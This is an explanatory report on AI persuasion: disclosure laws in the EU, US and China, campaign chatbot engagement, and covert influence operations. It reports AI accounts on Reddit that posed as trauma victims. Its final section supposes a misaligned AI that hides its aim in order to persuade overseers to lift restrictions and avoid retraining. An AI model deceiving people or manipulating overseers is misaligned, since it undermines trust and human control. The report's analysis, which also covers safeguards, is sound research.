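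According to the European Commission, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions, but does not list political persuasion among its examples.

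Providers can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. The average member of the likely audience must have almost no doubt, and a provider cannot rely on the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or others who may find the AI harder to recognise. A campaign chatbot may therefore still need the notice, even though 98% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised an unlabelled chatbot. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers would qualify for the exception.

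Most notices will therefore give most people information they already have, but they may still help the rest. If 2% of a chatbot's million users mistook it for a person, that would be 20,000 people. The share may be higher among people who use AI less than online survey participants do.

The notice matters more when an operator wants the AI to pass for a person. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot persuaded people more when it posed as a student, journalist or social worker. A campaign could not lawfully copy that method in the EU, but researchers can still study it because the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

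The duty to disclose covers only direct interaction with an AI. A canvasser who asks an AI to draft replies, reviews them properly and sends them personally does not have to mention the AI, so the voter would get its facts and arguments without being told where they came from. If AI persuades mainly through the information it provides, this arrangement could keep part of AI's advantage, although human review would slow the replies. The Commission tries to limit this loophole by saying that the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty.

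The guidelines set a stricter rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking, buying or handling correspondence. Agents must disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. This is the closest Article 50 comes to requiring disclosure of purpose, since a voter who learns that an agent works for a political party can often guess its aim. However, the article itself mentions only disclosing that a system is AI, so a court might not accept the Commission's broader reading. It is unclear whether a campaign chatbot that only argues for a policy would count as an agent, and even if it did, it would not have to reveal its instructions.

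### Published text and machine-readable marks

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the people or organisations that decide how to use an AI system, to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets this as covering opinions as well as facts, and subjects such as politics, public health and the environment. The rule generally doesn't cover ordinary product advertising or private correspondence.

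The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to compliance, includes an optional icon in three versions: a basic AI icon, one for fully generated content and one for partly modified content. In user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when text accompanied it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put the EU's content label on their chatbot notice, although the code does not cover chatbot notices.

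A publisher does not need to label the text if two conditions hold. First, either a person with relevant knowledge must have reviewed its substance, including at least its facts, or an editor must have exercised real control over it. Second, a person or organisation must take legal responsibility for publishing it, and readers must be able to find out who that is. A spelling check or a check by another AI does not count as review. If an AI makes substantive changes after the human review, the exception no longer applies.

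This exception could cover a lot of professional persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their AI-written policy messages by hand before testing labels on them. A campaign that checked its messages as carefully and took responsibility for them might not need a label.

EU labels will therefore appear mainly on text that nobody has properly checked or taken responsibility for. Altay and Gilardi found that readers who see "AI-generated" without a definition seem to assume that no human was involved, which will often be nearly true of text labeled under the EU rule. If readers learn what the label means, it may lower their trust more than the labels in past experiments did, but nobody appears to have tested this.

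Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Readers do not see these marks, so the marks cannot directly make a message less persuasive, but they may help platforms, journalists and researchers trace AI content. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the code of practice by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing gives companies a simpler way to show they comply with the marking and labelling rules.

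### Political advertising

Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since October 2025. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, political adverts must be labelled as political and name their sponsor. If a campaign uses personal data to target an advert, it must also tell recipients the main criteria and logic used to select them. Under Article 19, this includes whether the campaign used an AI system to target or deliver the advert.

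These rules reveal part of an advert's purpose, whether a human or an AI wrote it. They do not require a campaign to say that an AI wrote the advert or to publish the instructions it gave the AI.

The regulation also does not cover chatbots as such, because its duties apply to advertisements, not AI systems. A paid advert that invites voters to chat with a campaign's AI would need to name its sponsor. It is less clear whether any messages in the conversation that follows could count as political advertising. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treat chatbots as outside the regulation and suggest that lawmakers use its approach as a model for regulating chatbots.

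There is little evidence on how well that would work. Their purpose disclosure revealed much more than a sponsor's name, so naming only the sponsor might have a much smaller effect. A notice about targeting may not achieve much either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that targeted messages kept an advantage even when people knew they were being targeted.

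### The United States and China

Congress considered two bills in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, that would have introduced rules similar to the EU's labelling duty. Neither passed, according to Stanford HAI.

Some states have their own laws. California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, is unusual because it is explicitly about persuasion. It bans using a bot online to mislead a person in California about whether it is a bot, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication and so influence a purchase or a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

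The operator's purpose determines whether the California law applies, but the operator has to disclose only that it is using a bot and can keep the bot's goal and instructions secret. The law also applies only if the operator intends to mislead people, so it may not cover a campaign that lets them make their own assumptions about whether they are talking to a bot.

Newer state laws mostly address other problems. New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California passed a companion chatbot law the same year. Many states require disclaimers on some AI-generated political content, but these laws typically target realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates and would usually not cover a written argument about taxes. Legislatures revise these laws often, so the current wording may differ from the original.

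China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video. They require hidden labels in a file's metadata and, in many cases, visible labels too. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated, which gives platforms a larger role than Article 50 does. The labels disclose the content's origin but not its purpose. In the Chinese experiment, which took place before the measures applied, an AI notice made false health and food safety posts more credible. This gives some reason to doubt that visible labels will always make readers more careful.

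### Reasons for disclosure other than weaker persuasion

A notice that identifies an AI may be worth requiring even if it doesn't change how persuasive the AI is. The European Commission's reasons for Article 50 include preventing impersonation and fraud, protecting people's autonomy and dignity, and maintaining trust in public information.

Of the reasons to require disclosure, honesty depends least on experimental results. An operator who leads someone to believe that a machine is a person has deceived them, even if their opinion ends up the same.

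A notice also lets people choose whether to take part. Someone may not want to discuss their health or politics with a machine, however good its arguments are. Most persuasion experiments cannot measure this benefit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, required participants to complete at least two rounds of chat, and they point out that people could ignore a real campaign or leave sooner.

If a notice puts people off, it could reduce a campaign's total influence without making the AI less persuasive in each conversation. Suppose a chatbot moves each user 10 points, and a notice makes 20 of every 100 people leave before the chat starts. The average shift among those who stay is still 10 points, but across all 100 people it falls to 8. In the 2019 study of loan renewals, AI callers matched proficient humans only if they did not open by saying they were an AI, which suggests that early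 disclosure can have this effect.

Some of the rules also make it easier to hold people accountable. A publisher can avoid labelling AI text by taking editorial responsibility for it, and readers then know whom to blame for errors. Anyone who suspects a violation of the Act can complain to a national authority. Machine-readable marks can help independent researchers study how AI content spreads, although they don't show who posted a text or why.

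The Commission also hopes that chatbot notices will stop people from relying too much on AI and help them decide how far to trust it. This benefit depends on how people react. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice did not noticeably change people's opinion of the chatbot, but it might have more effect on someone who had mistaken the chatbot for a person.

The main argument against relying on identity rules is that they omit the information people most need. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden, and an AI label does not reveal that purpose. A campaign can comply with Article 50 while instructing its chatbot to argue for one side and never admit doing so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose keeping the identity notice and adding the purpose to it.

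Requiring chatbots to disclose their purpose has drawbacks. People who saw the purpose disclosure judged the campaign more harshly, which could discourage governments from using chatbots to explain a vaccine or a new benefit. Purpose is also harder to verify. An inspector may need only one conversation to check whether a chatbot identifies itself as an AI, but checking what its operator wants could require access to its instructions and training.

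### Who is bound by the EU rules

Violations of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

The Act applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, unless the providers could not have foreseen that use. It also applies to foreign deployers who intend or foresee that their content will reach people in the EU. Using an open-source system does not remove these duties. A company that retrains another firm's system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new version.

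Someone who uses a commercial chatbot to write political posts in a purely personal capacity does not have to label them, but someone who does the same work for a campaign organisation is covered by the organisation's duties.

Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers either. The European Commission encourages them to preserve labels and help users detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require them to. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks from deceptive images, audio and video, but that provision does not mention text.

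The rules are therefore likely to work best on companies and campaigns with a public name and money to lose. A covert foreign operation may have the same legal duties, but it has little reason to label its propaganda. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers, leave out the notice and post through accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people. An authority has to identify the operator before it can impose a fine.

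## Whether persuasion at scale needs concealment

Hiding that a persuader is an AI might lead more people to talk to it, and might make those who do change their minds more. Most experiments measure only how much people change their minds, so they cannot show how much total influence a campaign would lose by disclosing the AI.

### Contacts, conversations and lasting effects

A campaign's total influence is roughly the product of four quantities:

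total shift = N × e × d × r

N is the number of people the campaign contacts, and e is the share of them who engage. d is the average persuasive effect on those who engage, and r is the share of that effect that remains when it matters, for example on election day.

A 2026 congressional campaign provides a realistic figure for the share of voters who engage with a chatbot that texts them. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot.

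Nobody reported how far those conversations moved voters. If they moved each voter who took part by 13 points, about the AI's average in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with expert persuaders, the average effect across everyone contacted would be 0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.22 points. If only 1.9 points remained months later, as in those contests, the average would fall to about 0.03 points.

The 13 points are an assumption based on paid volunteers, who may differ from people who answer a campaign's text. Some who reply already support the candidate and can't be persuaded much further, and others write back to complain. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chats with paid survey participants and with people who had responded to adverts on Meta's platforms. The paid participants seemed more persuadable or more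 willing to engage.

Voters' preferences between candidates may also be harder to move than their views on a policy. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris, and chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. An effect of 4 points would average about 0.07 points over everyone texted.

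The effect also fades over time. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author on both that experiment and the levers study, said that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the United States and about half in Britain. A campaign that texts people in the last weeks before a vote would therefore lose much less of the effect than one that starts months earlier.

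Researchers who pay people to chat set e close to 1 and measure d. A few also measure r later. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, likewise observe that most research on AI persuasion examines attitude change under enforced exposure and ignores whether people see such outreach as legitimate.

### What disclosure does to engagement

The best-known evidence that disclosure drives people away is from 2019, well before chatbots like ChatGPT. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, randomly assigned to human workers or tightly structured voice chatbots. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, some customers heard at the start that the caller was a chatbot, while others heard later or not at all.

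Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Announcing the chatbot at the start cut purchases by 79.7%. An announced chatbot would therefore sell about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced worker (4 × 0.203 ≈ 0.8).

A customer has to stay on the call and be convinced before buying, so the 79.7% drop in purchases could reflect customers who hung up, customers who listened but were less convinced, or both. Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it performed well by objective measures. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call and when customers had used AI before. Many more people have used AI since 2019, so the drop may now be smaller, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model.

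Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, had a similar experience in 2024 when his campaign tried an AI that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Diemer said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer. But people hang up on ordinary recorded calls too, and Diemer had no calls from an undisclosed AI for comparison.

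The text chatbots of 2026 show at least that some people will talk to an AI that identifies itself. Parsi's campaign told voters at the start of each conversation that they were texting with a chatbot. Its engagement rate was 1.7%, compared with about 1.2% for Vector Political, a firm that reported over 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts. The comparison is loose because the campaigns texted different voters, some of Vector's chatbots also identified themselves, and the same person may have received several texts.

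The figure also depends heavily on what counts as engagement. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said 5% to 10% of people respond to texts and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.5% to 2% of recipients in a long exchange. Counting every reply as engagement would raise e, but d would have to fall, because a person who writes back one word is unlikely to move 13 points.

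A human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. A voter may therefore decide to answer before learning about the AI, and the disclosure can then affect only whether the conversation continues. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message. Disclosure at that point would test more directly whether people are willing to talk to an AI.

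People in the industry disagree about how much disclosing the AI makes its texts less effective. Josh Justice, who runs a platform for texts sent by human volunteers, told KERA News that a disclaimer makes AI texting more ethical but "defeats the purpose". Justice competes with the AI vendors, so he is not neutral. But some customers of AI firms seem to share his worry. In 2024, three companies said that campaigns would buy their tools only if the public would never find out. A vendor could settle much of the disagreement by adding a disclosure to a random half of its opening texts and comparing the replies.

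Without such a test, we can still calculate how much engagement an AI could lose by disclosing that it is an AI and remain more influential than human canvassers. In the expert contests, the AI moved people 12.9 points and professional canvassers moved them about 7. If both contacted the same number of people, the AI would have more total influence as long as its engagement rate was at least 54% of the canvassers'. With a loss as large as the one in the 2019 sales calls, it would have much less influence than they did.

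An AI can contact far more people than canvassers can. After an 80% loss of engagement, a campaign would need to contact five times as many people to have the same number of conversations, and additional texts are cheap. But a candidate for a single district may already have texted everyone on the list, and a national campaign may find that more messages make people less willing to answer any of them.

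### The cost of finding an audience

Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost to find people willing to talk to a political chatbot. In two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans, chatbots using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates, including real campaign adverts. The researchers then bought adverts on Meta that openly invited people to chat with an AI, at first without payment and then for $1. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

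| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert for a chat, no payment | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Meta advert for a chat, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chat with a Prolific user | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |
| Ordinary campaign advert on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |

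The effects here are changes in the share of people who support a policy, not points on an attitude scale. The researchers divided the cost of each contact by its effect to find the cost per person persuaded. For the unpaid chat, this is $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

This table's estimate that chat is cheaper than advertising depends on an assumption that strongly favours chat. Both methods had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points in the survey experiment. The researchers assumed that chat would keep all of that effect outside the experiment and that the advert would keep only 1%, because people watch real adverts with much less attention. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked.

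The median answer was 14%. With that figure, the advert would have an effect of 0.7 percentage points and cost about $7 per person persuaded, far below any of the chat estimates. If the unpaid chat also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $525 per person. People who type replies are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so chat should lose less of its effect, but nobody knows how much less. The study is therefore weak evidence that chat is the cheaper method.

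It is better evidence about scale. The paid Meta advert reached 8,253 users, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people, or 0.04% of the audience. Even this estimate may be too high, because a university ran the adverts, and people respond to universities more readily than to other organisations.

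Newer models are more persuasive. In a 2026 benchmark study, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign advert raised it by 13.5. An effect one and a half times as large would cut the cost per person persuaded by a third, if the gain lasted, but it would not affect the 99% of Meta users who ignored the invitation. Felix Simon similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

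### The missing effects in elections

If AI can persuade so well, its influence should perhaps be visible by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published two weeks after the US midterm elections, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it isn't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that and then lost badly. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the Republicans' AI adverts had won over many voters late in the campaign, one would expect the polls to have underestimated the Republicans instead.

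Tadepalli also cites the low engagement with text chatbots and the failure of foreign influence operations to find an audience. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants agree to pay attention, probably hold their views loosely, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, while real voters can ignore the message.

This is a good argument against expecting AI to swing elections soon, but the election evidence is of little use for judging whether AI conversations change minds. Most of the money went on adverts, which AI made cheaper to produce but viewers cannot reply to. The experiments with the largest effects tested live conversation, which only a few campaigns used.

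An effect of the expected size would also be too small to detect in election results. If a campaign texted every voter in a district, 1.7% of them engaged, and its chatbot was as persuasive as in the expert contests, the average shift in attitudes would be 0.22 points. No analyst could find that shift in a race where the polls were wrong by four points for other reasons.

Tadepalli's account of text messaging combines figures from different campaigns. It says that 1.7% of one campaign's voters responded and that 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour. The 1.7% is from Parsi's campaign, but the time spent is Santalucia's figure for Vector's conversations, so the two shouldn't be multiplied. Neither figure measures attitude change. A campaign could measure it by randomly choosing which voters to text and then surveying both the voters it texted, including those who never replied, and the voters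 it didn't.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, even with widespread AI use, and that durably changing public opinion will stay hard. It predicts that AI will matter more because it makes propaganda and monitoring cheaper for groups with few resources, and because it lets states build their preferred narratives into the technology.

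That last route avoids the engagement problem. Six chatbot services, including ChatGPT, had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. A company or government that controls such a service does not need to buy adverts or send texts, because people start the conversations themselves.

### Where an openly labelled AI is enough

An AI has little reason to pass for a person when people have already come to it and it persuades mainly through its arguments. In the election experiments, for example, participants knew they would be talking to an AI, and the conversations still moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote, though they may not have voted that way.

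Chen and colleagues tested directly whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it poses as a human. In their first experiment, a chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. It identified itself as an AI to some people and as another human participant to the rest. The chats moved people 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two identities was 0.00. The standard error of 0.033 implies an interval of about 0.065 points either way, so posing as a human could have added at most about 18% to the effect. The difference was still not significant five weeks later.

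This result is more precise than most earlier evidence on identity in live chat, but it is unclear how many people believed the chatbot was human. It also differs from Ballot and colleagues' finding that a supposed human was more persuasive about COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

How much the arguments matter may also vary between models. Instructions to use facts and evidence increased persuasion in the levers study, but they gave no overall advantage in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, where they made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models less so. Conversations that urged people to take concrete action were associated with larger shifts, while the use of named sources and numbers was not. This is weak evidence about causes, because a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who already seem convinced. Even if urging action does persuade people, a chatbot can do it without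 pretending to be human.

Being open about the AI may even help a campaign. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with technology, told CBS News that some voters who would not talk to a stranger at the door may talk to a chatbot. Santalucia described a woman who knew she was texting a "digital assistant" and told it about her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. One story from a vendor is weak evidence, but people may find it easier to confide in something they don't expect to judge them. They may not realise that the campaign can read the whole conversation.

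### Where hiding matters

False personal testimony works only if readers don't know that an AI made it up. In 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there for several months as an experiment. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor.

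Forum users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. After strong objections from the forum, they decided not to publish.

The experiment in the draft had no openly labelled AI accounts, so it cannot show how much hiding the AI contributed, although the draft is often taken as proof that hidden AI is far more persuasive. The human baseline came from ordinary users who may have put little effort into a comment. It was also unusually easy to find an audience on the forum, since its users had asked for counterarguments. Hiding the AI clearly gave the researchers access to the forum, whose rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and they argued that they could not run a realistic test if people knew. It also made the false testimony believable.

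Fake crowds depend on hiding that one operator controls many accounts. If 300 accounts praise a policy, a reader may conclude that it is popular. A reader who learns that a single company runs all of them has evidence of only one opinion. An AI label on each post might not reveal this, because 300 real people could each have used an AI to write their own post. Tadepalli describes how the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts that opposed export controls and argued that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. There is no evidence that they changed many minds.

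Operators also hide to keep their access to platforms. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on covert operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. If an operation announced its sponsor, AI companies and social networks could easily shut its accounts, whatever readers thought of the posts.

These operations hid both the AI and the sponsor, but concealment has not been enough to make them successful. As Tadepalli recounts, OpenAI's first report covered five operations and rated their reach on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

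This record probably understates what covert operations can do. That first report is from 2024, when models were much weaker, and OpenAI can report only the operations it detects. A successful operation may be better at avoiding detection, or it may run an open-weight model that no company monitors. But an operation that changed many minds would probably attract attention eventually, so the lack of known successes is some evidence that none has done so.

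An AI label does not reveal a chatbot's aims, and for ordinary chatbots these are the most relevant thing to conceal. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a campaign chatbot's aim and instructions, its persuasive effect roughly halved. The same could apply to a general assistant whose operator has secretly instructed it to favour a policy or a product. Its users would know that it is an AI and would choose to use it, so an operator who hid the aim could keep both a high engagement rate and the full persuasive effect.

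### An AI persuading the people who oversee it

The same reasoning applies to the worry that a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, might try to talk people into helping it. Tadepalli describes this as a threat to human control, because an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own could convince humans to act for it. It would most need to convince its overseers, the staff who test it, monitor it and decide what it may do.

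Low engagement would not protect overseers. They have to read what the AI writes, so e is close to 1, and the AI may need to convince very few of them. It would also help less that persuasion fades. A voter has to stay convinced until election day, but an overseer convinced for one afternoon could give the AI access that is hard to take back.

Everyone involved already knows that an AI in this position is an AI, so it would gain nothing by hiding that, but it could gain by hiding its aim. A request for fewer restrictions would alarm an overseer if the AI said it wanted to avoid being retrained, but might seem reasonable if the AI said it wanted to finish a task faster. The experiments on disclosing a persuader's purpose suggest that an overseer who knew the real aim would resist more.

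A law can require the operator of a campaign chatbot to publish its purpose. That remedy fails with a misaligned AI, because its developers may not know its purpose and so could not disclose it. They could only give a general warning, like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, that an AI may have motives other than giving accurate information. Overseers presumably know this already, but a long run of good work could make the warning seem less relevant. Jones and colleagues' participants, for example, gave in to GPT-5 far more often after a perfect record than after a mixed one.

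Overseers also have protections that the participants in these experiments lacked. They can check the AI's claims with other tools, take days to decide and ask colleagues. Requiring two people to approve each request could help a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each request has a 5% chance of convincing any one overseer. If one approval is enough, an AI that makes 20 requests has about a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. If two overseers must both agree, the chance falls to about 5%. This assumes that the two overseers judge independently and that earlier requests don't affect later ones. In practice, an argument that convinces one expert is more likely to convince another, so the second approval would help less.

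None of these experiments tested whether an AI can persuade someone to grant it authority when the stakes are high. They measured opinions, quiz answers, petition signatures, choices of books and gifts of about a pound at most. The results could understate how persuasive an AI would be, because an overseer who has worked with one for months may trust it more than any participant trusted a chatbot after 14 minutes. They could also overstate it, because people may resist much harder when a mistake would have serious consequences, as the Chinese borrowers did when an AI asked them for money.
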